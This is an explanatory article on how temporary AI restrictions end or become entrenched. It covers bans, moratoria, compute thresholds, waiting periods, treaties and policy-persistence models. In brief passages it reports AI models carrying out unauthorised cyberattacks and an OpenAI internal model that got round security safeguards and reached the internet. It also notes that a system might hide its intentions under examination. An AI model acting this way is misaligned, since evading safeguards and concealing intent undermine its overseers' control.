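# Sunset clauses, periodic review and entrenchment in AI restriction regimes

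## Tool AI, general AI and temporary restrictions

An AI restriction regime is a set of rules that forbid or limit some development or use of artificial intelligence, and the bodies that enforce them. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would temporarily halt the most capable AI systems while leaving narrower ones alone. Lawmakers have a few ways to keep a restriction temporary. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to reassess a rule but does not itself end it. An agency can also relax a rule in steps, each dependent on the results of the last. Entrenchment, a rule's resistance to removal for reasons other than its continuing merits, works against all of these. Few AI restrictions have reached an end date, so most evidence on how well these methods work comes from other fields, such as drug control.

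### Tool AI and general AI

Tool AI performs bounded tasks for a user and does not pursue open-ended goals on its own. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a clear example. A biologist enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and the program predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape. It has no other function and stops once it returns the prediction.

General AI can do most cognitive work across domains, and in most proposals the term also implies that the system can act autonomously. The closest product on the market may be GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Brockman has a commercial interest in that claim, and there is no agreed test for the label. The newest models' behaviour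 is easier to establish. They solve complex, multi-step problems on their own and write their own internal code, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as the Associated Press reported in CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The boundary between the two categories has blurred because companies now build tool products on top of general models (a model is the trained program at the core of an AI product). Grok Build, formerly Cursor, is a tool for writing software. Under an agreement of December 2026, it offers its users OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. A programmer who buys a coding tool therefore also gets access to a candidate for general AI. The product remains a tool because of its interface, its instructions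 and a contract, which nearly lapsed. In August, OpenAI announced that it planned to stop supplying the models because it could not be confident that SpaceX, which owns Grok Build, would keep to its terms of service. The new agreement has stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs.

A rule that applies to products would not reach Astra as long as it sat inside a coding tool, whereas a rule that applies to a model's capabilities would cover Grok Build and every other narrow product that runs on the same model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the capability route in the bill they launched in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, the usual term for AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across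 a broad range of tasks, and any system that a developer could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a narrow interface would not exempt a system. The threshold seems to have changed within the month. The Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), uses only "exceeds", which would leave a system that only matches human performance outside the ban.

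### Why some people want general AI restricted, and what others would lose

The main worry is loss of control. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that supports compulsory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press that models get harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, and that it is getting harder to find out why they behave as they do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette". In a September poll that CityNews cites, 64% of Americans thought AI had developed "too fast".

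Some of the people building these systems share the worry. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned with human values. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify removing every limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also warns of misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of serious economic disruption. He concedes that critics have accused his company of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. That criticism is relevant because a warning about a product's power also advertises the product. But Russell and Purser, who do not sell models, reach similar conclusions.

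Those who oppose a halt point to the benefits it would delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later illustrates the harm delay can do. OpenAI cites scientific discovery, new businesses, medical treatments and defence against cyberattacks. Amodei (2026) also makes a strategic argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because well-made AI is likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

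Much of this disagreement is about how many of the benefits require general AI. A restriction that exempted tool AI would hold back little medical progress if programs like AlphaFold could deliver most of the new treatments, but a great deal if that progress now depends on systems that plan and run research themselves. Nobody has settled this question, and Amodei's forecast of five to ten years comes from someone whose company sells general models.

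Even people who favour a halt disagree about how long it should last. Some would welcome a halt of years or decades but would regard a permanent one as a catastrophe. They argue that general AI becomes easier to build as chips and science improve, so a permanent halt would require governments either to hold back science as a whole or to monitor the world's computers ever more closely. Others reply that narrow AI could help with verification and defence, and that slower progress is compatible with a good future. On either view, a restriction that is easy to enforce in its first year may be harder to enforce in its thirtieth.

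### Bans, moratoria, licensing rules and compute limits

A ban forbids an activity indefinitely. Under the Sanders and Casar proposal, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and only a further Act of Congress could change that. A moratorium is a halt declared temporary when it is adopted, and it can end on a set date or after a specified event. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation to safeguard the public from the dangers of AI. Supporters of a moratorium often want more time to prepare. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants all frontier AI development to stop, and its director argues that the pause would let a slow-moving Congress write good law.

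A licensing rule permits an activity to those who first obtain approval. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to test models, with the power to block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish-language comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals. OpenAI's essay proposes a similar arrangement without the state, in which a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive level of capability. How much a licence restricts depends on who grants it, so the restriction can tighten or loosen without any change to the law. The same rule works as a ban if the regulator approves nobody and as little more than a register if it approves everybody.

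A compute limit caps the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) that a developer may use to train a model. Exceeding a cap would be an offence, whereas exceeding a reporting threshold brings a system within a bill's rules. S. 2938, a bill before the Senate, sets such a threshold by defining an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days.

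A cap on computation is attractive because an inspector can estimate the computation from the number of chips and the time planned, before the model exists. But training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed cap becomes looser in effect without any official deciding to change it. Amodei considers both a cap on the computation that companies use to improve AI and a bar on training or deploying models above a given capability without suitable safeguards. He prefers the second and would let regulators set the thresholds, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, an article in Chinese on the two essays. Capability is hard to measure, though. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is difficult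 to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Diario TI notes.

Some proposals only slow development down. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei, its CEO, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Each waiting period ends automatically and a new one starts with the next model, so a further decision is needed only to change the length of the wait or abolish it.

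A single law can combine several kinds of restriction. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has rules in place, and then require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system. Ending the pause would therefore leave developers subject to the ban and the approval requirement, rather than restoring the rules that applied before the law.

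### The position in December 2026

No country has a general ban on general AI in force, and recent restraint at the frontier in the United States has been largely voluntary. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital, a small outlet (*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of the work, from November until at least January, though smaller research runs continue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that he will extend the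 delay if security has not improved enough (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for them to hire external auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The September bill to ban superintelligence was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That improves the prospects of some federal AI law, but probably not of a ban. The leading proposals concern safety standards, independent evaluation and incident reporting, Congress has reached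 no consensus even on those, and Trump opposes anything that might hinder the industry.

### Two ways a temporary restriction can fail

A temporary restriction can outlast the reason for it, or end while that reason still holds. If a restriction on general AI lasted too long, people would go without the treatments, growth and defences that Amodei and OpenAI describe, while lifting it too soon could lead to the loss of control that Russell fears, which might be impossible to undo.

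Applying either description requires knowing the reason for the halt, and supporters of the same halt may have different reasons. Irreplaceable's director sees a pause as giving Congress time to legislate, so its purpose is complete when a good law passes, whether or not the models have become any safer. OpenAI expects limits on superintelligence to rise as confidence in safety techniques and human capabilities grow, which depends on evidence and has no natural date. The company's own September pause, which it both imposed and ended, shows the same difficulty. Cutting off internet access may well have removed the reason for the pause within 11 days if that reason was one hole in the company's network security, but 11 days were probably not enough if the reason was that models had begun to get round safeguards in general.

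Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised at some point to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their ability to make it safe, but the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Anthropic's later delay weakens this charge somewhat. But a company that sets its own condition for pausing can also relax it, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

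A reviewer should compare the expected loss from lifting a restriction with the expected loss from keeping it. Suppose reviews are annual, and let p be the probability that the reason for the restriction still holds, H the loss from lifting it if the reason holds, and B the benefit lost by keeping it another year if the reason has gone. The expected loss is p × H from lifting and (1 − p) × B from keeping, so keeping is better when p is greater than B / (B + H). If H and B are equal, the reviewer should keep the restriction only if its reason is more likely than not to hold. If H is 99 times B, a probability just above 1% is enough to justify keeping it.

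This calculation is crude because it ignores what a year of research might teach, but it shows why the two sides talk past each other. Someone who includes human extinction in H will hardly ever find p low enough to lift a restriction, so a moratorium based on that reasoning could be temporary in name only. Amodei's strategic argument changes the calculation because keeping the halt is also dangerous if authoritarian states keep developing AI in the meantime.

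The form of a restriction affects whether it is more likely to last too long or end too soon. A ban with no end date will outlast its reason unless enough legislators vote to repeal it. A moratorium with a fixed end date will end on that date, whatever the evidence shows, unless the legislature acts. If a restriction ends on a finding, for instance that safeguards are sufficient, whoever makes the finding decides when it ends. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would verify compliance, where the first limit would lie or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

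## How current AI restrictions and proposals would end

Anyone drafting a temporary restriction has to decide who can end it and what happens by default if that person or body does nothing. The default matters because inaction is common, for example when a legislature is deadlocked or an agency lacks the staff to finish a task on time.

Current AI restrictions and proposals handle their ending in five ways. Some rules, such as those with a sunset clause, end on a fixed date. Some end when a condition is met, such as the passage of a law, and normally stay in force until then. Others end when an official or a company decides they should. Waiting periods run for a set number of days after an event, such as the completion of a new model, and start again at the next one. The remaining rules have no end provision and last until they are repealed.

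These kinds overlap. For instance, an agency may have discretion to extend a waiting period. Conditions also vary in how much judgement they require. Anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law, but whether safeguards are "adequate" is a matter of opinion, and if the text does not say who decides, an agency or a court will.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders said that the bill he introduced with Casar would "permanently ban" the development of superintelligence, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Lifting the ban would require both chambers to pass a repeal and the president to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a repeal by refusing to end debate.

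Some supporters may have a shorter period in mind. The Los Angeles Times reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". His wording is compatible with lifting the ban one day, but the sponsors describe no procedure for doing so.

Repealing the ban might not restore the situation that existed before it. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer could not recover a destroyed system, though it could presumably train another. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. If those negotiations led to a treaty, it could still bind the country after Congress repealed the domestic ban.

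The bill's pause on other advanced AI would instead end once the new department is "up and running" and has established clear rules and processes for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar's summary does not name an official who would declare the pause over. In practice, the department would probably end it by publishing its rules.

Before the pause could end, Congress would have to fund the cabinet-level department, the president would have to nominate a secretary, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. The department would then have to write its rules, which under ordinary federal procedure means publishing a draft and considering public comments. Delay at any of these steps would prolong the pause, so a president who disliked it would have a reason to hurry, and might try to end it with a small staff and minimal rules.

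The word "clear" offers some protection against that, but a court would have to decide what it means. That could well happen in a criminal trial, because a person who violated the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. A developer that resumed work after the department published weak rules could face these penalties if a judge later found that the pause had never ended.

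Scientists would have less say over the end of the pause than the sponsors' language suggests. Sanders said that the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop the safety rules. In the summary, the experts sit on an advisory board, so the department would make the decisions. Casar said the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, such as AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. He did not say whether those halts would end with the pause.

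Under the approval requirement that follows the pause, officials would review models one at a time, and each model would stay off the market until they approved it. A department that was slow to review applications would hold back only the models in its queue, whereas a delay in writing the rules would prolong the pause for everyone.

### Bills that end with a law or on a date

Sanders's data-centre moratorium, now before the U.S. Senate, would end when Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time anyway, so this condition gives it no new power, but Congress could trigger it unintentionally. If the condition is worded as broadly as the bill's title, it could be disputed whether a later safety law that never mentioned data centres was enough, and construction firms would have good reason to argue in court that it was. Congress could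 avoid the dispute by stating in the later law whether the moratorium was over.

Fixed end dates are rarer. S. 2938, the September 2025 Senate bill with the threshold of 10^26 training operations, includes one. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation.

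The same bill would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without meeting duties such as supplying detailed information about its training and architecture. The fine would be at least $1 million per day of violation, according to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki. The seven-year limit applies to the testing programme. If the deployment ban had no matching end date, a developer's duties in the eighth year would be unclear. A court might treat the ban as lapsed because there was no longer a programme to comply with, or as still in force with no way to satisfy it.

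Under a separate process for changing the bill's threshold, the Energy Secretary can propose a new definition of an advanced system, but Congress must approve it before it takes effect, according to Congress Docket. If either does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^26 operations, and more developers would cross it each year as chips get cheaper.

### Halts that wait for evidence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has no legal force. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

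The prohibition could end only with both scientific consensus and public support. Even then, nobody would be obliged to lift it, because "not before" sets only the earliest point at which it could end. By contrast, "until", the word in Sanders and Casar's summary, suggests that the pause ends once its condition is met.

A legislature that adopted the Statement's conditions would have to decide who judges whether they have been met. It could ask a national academy of sciences to report on expert opinion, or commission a survey of researchers. It could measure public support through polls, a referendum or its own vote. Each option would give different people the power to end the prohibition. A survey would need rules on whom to ask, since computer scientists employed by AI companies might answer differently from those at universities.

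*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips to check compliance. These restrictions would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks, and governments would have to agree that this condition had been met.

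Unlike domestic laws, treaties can also end for one member at a time. A country that withdraws is no longer bound by the restriction, but the others still are, at least on paper. In a coalition built around two rivals, the withdrawal of either would probably end the halt in practice, since neither is likely to hold back while the other trains larger models. Either rival could therefore end the halt alone, although the intended route would require agreement.

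### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days after they finish training a much more capable model before using it in research on its successors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They could still use it for safety work during that time. The wait would end without anyone having to find that the model was safe, but a qualified agency could extend it.

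The power to extend could matter more than the length of the initial wait. Diario TI mentions no limit on the number of extensions and no test the agency would have to apply. Without either, an agency could extend the wait indefinitely, in effect banning one use of the model. But an agency without the staff to examine a model within 60 days would miss its chance, and the model would go into research. Somebody would also have to decide which models counted as much more capable. If developers decided this themselves, they could avoid the wait by describing a new model as a minor update.

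Amodei's other proposals have different defaults. Under his testing rules, a model would go ahead unless regulators blocked it. He would also make models above certain capability thresholds wait until safety had improved to match, but he suggests no values for the thresholds. A slow regulator would therefore let models through under the testing rules but could hold them back under the thresholds.

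Amodei presents Anthropic's own 14-day wait as an experiment and says it may get longer, but the company could also drop it. The company also decides when to end its delay in training its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, so there is no particular fault whose repair would end it. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay, but outsiders cannot tell from that number how many remain or how many fixes would be enough.

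The total delay from the waits depends partly on how many models developers train. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Anthropic's Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the level of AI that worries him. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 60-day waits would total 360 days. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate.

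Adding up the waits may even overstate the delay, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in the simulation, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had argued that pacing could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two". One simulation cannot settle how long the delay would be, but this result suggests that the waiting period would delay superintelligence by that much only if the agency extended it often or other rules caused most of the delay.

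### Expiry dates that allow more restriction

Some sunset clauses in AI bills apply to preemption rather than to a restriction on AI. Preemption is a federal provision that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In 2025, a Republican proposal in President Trump's tax bill would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, objected that AI was moving too quickly for a ten-year block and that, without a federal plan, neither the states nor Washington would be able to act, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

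The draft Great American AI Act would preempt state AI laws for three years. States could then regulate again, so if Congress did nothing, AI companies would probably face more rules. The word "moratorium" can be confusing because in the debate over the ten-year proposal, which Amodei called a "moratorium", it meant a halt on state law-making, whereas the moratorium Sanders proposes would halt part of the industry.

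Preemption also affects which restrictions remain after a federal one expires. Amodei now argues that a federal safety law should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas, a position that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that arrangement, a federal halt could end on schedule while a stricter state law stayed in force. A company that sells the same model across the country would still have to comply with the state law, so the end of the federal halt might change little for it.

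### Deciders and defaults

| Instrument | What ends it | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Repeal | Congress and the president | The ban continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | A working regulator with rules and review processes | Probably the new department, subject to the courts | The pause continues |
| Data-centre moratorium | A law that safeguards the public from AI | Congress, subject to the courts | The moratorium continues |
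| S. 2938: testing programme | Seven years | Congress, if it wants to renew | The programme ends |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus and public support, at the earliest | Unspecified | The prohibition continues |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Agreement that AI can proceed without catastrophic risks, or withdrawal | Member states | The halt continues |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days | An agency, if it wants to extend | The wait ends |
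| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | Anthropic | The wait ends |
| Great American AI Act (draft): preemption | Three years | Congress, if it wants to extend | States can regulate again |

The halts on development in the table all continue if nobody acts, and none has an end date. Adding one would be easy, but its effect would depend on the wording. If Congress amended the Sanders and Casar bill so that its pause ended after two years or when the department's rules were ready, whichever came first, the pause would lapse after two years even if the department never opened. This would guard against a halt that outlasts its reason. If the amendment instead said "whichever comes later", the pause would last at least two years and continue until the rules were ready, which would guard against ending it too soon. Amodei's extendable wait is a compromise, since it lapses on its own but gives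 an agency a limited time to prevent that.

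## Entrenchment: how a temporary rule becomes hard to remove

A law's text determines what happens to a restriction if legislators do nothing, but they often act. They can keep renewing a temporary pause or repeal a permanent ban a month after passing it. How long a restriction lasts therefore also depends on its entrenchment, the degree to which factors other than its merits make it hard to remove.

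### Formal and functional entrenchment

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment, in its most general sense, as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would or should be. That definition needs a point of comparison, and the paper uses two. A rule can count as entrenched if a present majority wants to drop it and cannot, or if it is harder to remove than it was to adopt.

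These comparisons can give different answers. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence, 41 senators could usually block its repeal, so the ban could survive even if a majority wanted to remove it. But passing the ban would normally have required the same 60 votes, so it would be no harder to remove than it was to adopt. Anyone who calls such a ban entrenched should say which comparison they mean.

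Formal entrenchment uses legal rules to make a law harder to change. The US Constitution is the standard example, since an amendment needs two thirds of each chamber of Congress and three quarters of the states. An ordinary AI law could not protect itself this way, because American courts and scholars have long held that a legislature may not pass an unrepealable statute or require a supermajority to repeal one.

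A treaty can add a formal barrier to leaving, such as a notice period, but the barrier is often low. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. It is still in force more than sixty years later, so something other than its exit clause must explain why it has lasted.

Functional entrenchment works through politics. Congress can repeal Social Security, the US public pension programme, by an ordinary vote. Before the programme began, older Americans were not a powerful political group. The pensions gave them something to defend and the resources to organise, which made repeal politically dangerous. Levinson and Sachs report that President Roosevelt intended this.

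Functional entrenchment can also be physical. Levinson and Sachs borrow the example of a legislature that wants to keep cyclists out of a park permanently. It cannot pass an unrepealable ban, but it can replace the concrete paths with gravel, so that a later legislature would have to pay for new paths to bring the cyclists back. A government that dismantled its advanced chip factories during an AI halt would entrench the halt in the same way, on a larger scale.

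A policy can become entrenched by strengthening its supporters or weakening its opponents, by changing who takes part in politics, or by moving decisions about it to a friendlier body. An AI halt might do all of these by enriching firms that sell permitted tools, driving the developers of general AI abroad, and leaving the decision to lift the halt with a department created to enforce it.

The repeal of a rule can become entrenched in the same way. When the United States deregulated its airlines, the industry became less united and lost some of its ability to lobby for the old system. If a government lifted an AI restriction and a large industry grew around general AI, restoring the restriction could be politically difficult even if new evidence of danger appeared.

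### Would the rule be adopted today?

A long-lasting rule is not necessarily entrenched. Laws against murder have lasted because people still want them. Levinson and Sachs distinguish entrenchment from continued support by asking whether a present majority would enact the rule again. A majority would clearly reenact laws against murder, but people who call Social Security entrenched doubt that a majority would choose it again in its current form.

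The test is useful for AI restrictions because it requires a rule to be justified by its reasons rather than its age. But it can mislead a reviewer in several ways.

A rule can change what people want. Americans may support Social Security because experience taught them that compulsory saving is a good idea, or because they relied on it and saved less. Levinson and Sachs take present preferences as given, so they count neither kind of support as entrenchment. But someone reviewing a rule on its merits should treat the two differently, because learning is a reason to keep the rule, whereas reliance may only be a reason to remove it slowly. Voters might support a halt after ten years because they had learned more about the risks, or because they had never seen general AI do anything useful.

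The phrase "if it did not exist" is also unclear when applied to a rule that works. Suppose a halt has prevented developers from building a dangerous system. Voters asked whether they would adopt the halt today may see no danger and say no, although the danger is absent only because of the halt. Asking them instead to imagine that the halt had never existed requires them to guess how technology would have developed over a decade without it.

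Legislatures also fail to pass many measures that most people support, so if Congress would not pass the restriction today, that might reflect deadlock rather than opposition. A better question is whether a majority would favour it after hearing the current evidence.

Finally, a rule may pass the test because of a lobby it created. To avoid this, a reviewer has to imagine that nobody has yet invested in the rule. An economic model shows how much difference that can make.

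### Coate and Morris's model of policy persistence

An explanation of why a policy persists has to show how introducing it changes what happens later. The usual explanation is that the people who benefit organise to defend the policy, but Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, point out that this is incomplete. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they were presumably strong enough to obtain it, so the subsidy would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it.

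Their answer is that people invest to benefit from a policy, and the investment makes the policy worth more to them. The model has one firm, one politician and two years. The figures here are illustrative but satisfy the model's conditions.

A firm earns 10 a year from exports. It could instead produce for the home market, where it would earn 14 with a tariff and 6 without one. Switching in either direction costs 2. The tariff costs the public 12 a year when the firm produces for the home market. A politician values both the country's total wealth and his own income, and will sacrifice 2 of the country's wealth to gain 1 for himself. The firm can offer him a contribution in return for the tariff.

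What happens in the second year depends on where the firm is when the year begins:

| | Firm is exporting | Firm already serves the home market |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the tariff to the firm | 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 | 14 − (10 − 2) = 6 |
| Loss to the country from the tariff | 10 − (14 − 2 − 12) = 10 | (10 − 2) − (14 − 12) = 6 |
| Contribution the politician needs | 10 / 2 = 5 | 6 / 2 = 3 |
| Result | The firm won't pay, so no tariff | The firm pays, so the tariff continues |

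The firm that has already switched will pay the politician more to keep the rule, because it would have to pay the switching cost again to go back. The politician will also accept less, because the country would bear that cost if he refused.

The firm looks ahead when it chooses where to operate in the first year. If the tariff exists that year, an exporter that switches earns 12 in the first year and 11 in the second, after paying the contribution. That totals 23, compared with 20 if it stays in exports. Without a first-year tariff, switching would earn only 15, so the firm stays in exports. The tariff therefore exists in the second year only if it existed in the first, although the politician's preferences and the market have not changed.

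If switching were free, the tariff would be worth 4 to the firm wherever it started, so the past would not matter. In the model, policies therefore persist more when people have sunk more money into adapting to them. For an AI restriction, this suggests looking at how much firms have spent on products, staff and contracts that only pay off while the restriction lasts.

Coate and Morris also show how the fear of persistence can block a useful temporary measure. Suppose the tariff brought the public an extra benefit of 18 in the first year only. If it ended after a year, the public would be 6 better off (18 − 12 = 6). If it lasted both years, the public would be 6 worse off (18 − 24 = −6), so voters who expect it to last have good reason to oppose it from the start. The main point in the abstract of the published version, *Policy persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1999), is that voters withhold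 support from policies with temporary benefits because they believe the policies will persist. For the same reason, an AI pause could fail to win support even from people who would welcome a short one.

The model depends on the strong assumption that only the firm can lobby, because the cost to each citizen is too small to be worth organising against. Coate and Morris acknowledge that if citizens could organise, policies that reduce total wealth would not survive. They also assume that voters cannot respond to the tariff by electing a politician who is harder to influence. The first assumption fits tariffs better than it fits a halt on general AI, whose costs would fall heavily on a few rich companies with plenty of reason to fight it.

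There is more theory about policy persistence than evidence of how often it happens. Coate and Morris cite American farm support, which continued long after its recipients had become wealthier than the taxpayers paying for it. But this example is well known because the support lasted, and temporary programmes that ended on time attract less attention. In an abstract quoted in Cowen's *Persistence in policy* (2023), the Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff described his study of close votes as the first systematic evidence on how persistent policy choices are.

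### Emergency powers after the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew during the world wars and the Depression and shrank afterwards, but never back to the size it would have reached without them. Part of his explanation is that crises change what citizens expect the government to do. If he is right, a halt adopted after an AI disaster might leave a larger regulator and greater public tolerance for controls after it ended.

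One objection to Higgs's argument is that government also grew greatly in countries that avoided much of the crisis. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars and still built one of the largest welfare states in the world, so rising incomes and voters' demands may explain much of the growth that Higgs attributes to emergencies. Another objection is that some emergency powers lasted and others did not. The United States ended its wartime rationing of petrol, meat and sugar by 1947, but it still deducts income tax from wages, a system it introduced in 1943. Rationing was a daily nuisance to almost everybody, whereas deducting tax from wages is convenient for the government and for many taxpayers. Higgs's argument is about the overall size and scope of government, so it is a weak guide to whether a particular restriction will survive.

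### The argument that an AI pause would become indefinite

In 2023, critics of an AI pause set out in detail the worry that a temporary rule could become hard to remove. One of them put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable expiry date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation, though they need not last forever. He defined advanced AI as systems that can cheaply automate nearly all human intellectual labour.

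This estimate is the chance that society will impose such restrictions by any route, such as banning advanced AI outright, extending a temporary pause, or writing safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. The chance that a pause, once adopted, would become indefinite could be higher or lower.

The argument about temporary pauses has four main premises:

1. Governments would want proof that advanced AI was safe before they lifted the pause.
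2. Nobody knows how to supply that proof, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination.
3. Chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause, so lifting it would allow a sudden jump in capability. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the jump would be and the more frightening it would be to lift it.
4. People with other motives, such as workers worried about their jobs, would join those who wanted to keep the pause.

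If all four hold, governments would keep extending the pause unless there were a breakthrough in safety research. The critics' main historical example is Germany, which shut down some of its reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then made the closures part of a complete phase-out. Germans had been campaigning against nuclear power for decades, though, so the phase-out may reflect what a majority wanted rather than entrenchment.

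The first premise is the easiest to change. A legislature could require evidence that a particular kind of system was safe enough for a particular use, and release systems one kind at a time. The third premise is weaker if the pause also limits chip production or if governments lift it gradually, but chip limits would hurt industries unrelated to general AI. The second premise is the most serious because it concerns what researchers can know, which better drafting cannot fix. But if it is true, a long pause may be justified. The rule would then last because the reason for it lasts, and critics and supporters would be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

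### Why a pause might collapse instead

Restrictions on profitable technology may be more likely to end early than to last too long. Most of the moratoria that have lasted, such as those on human cloning and heritable gene editing, cover activities with little immediate profit. A country that broke a moratorium on general AI could become very rich. If a halt left some countries out, pressure to lift it would also grow as they caught up. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. A lasting restriction came only with the treaty of 1963.

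*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) supports a long halt but acknowledges a difference from earlier restrictions. Many of those applied to technologies that offered little immediate gain, but AI will probably bring large economic and military advantages before the point at which its development has to stop.

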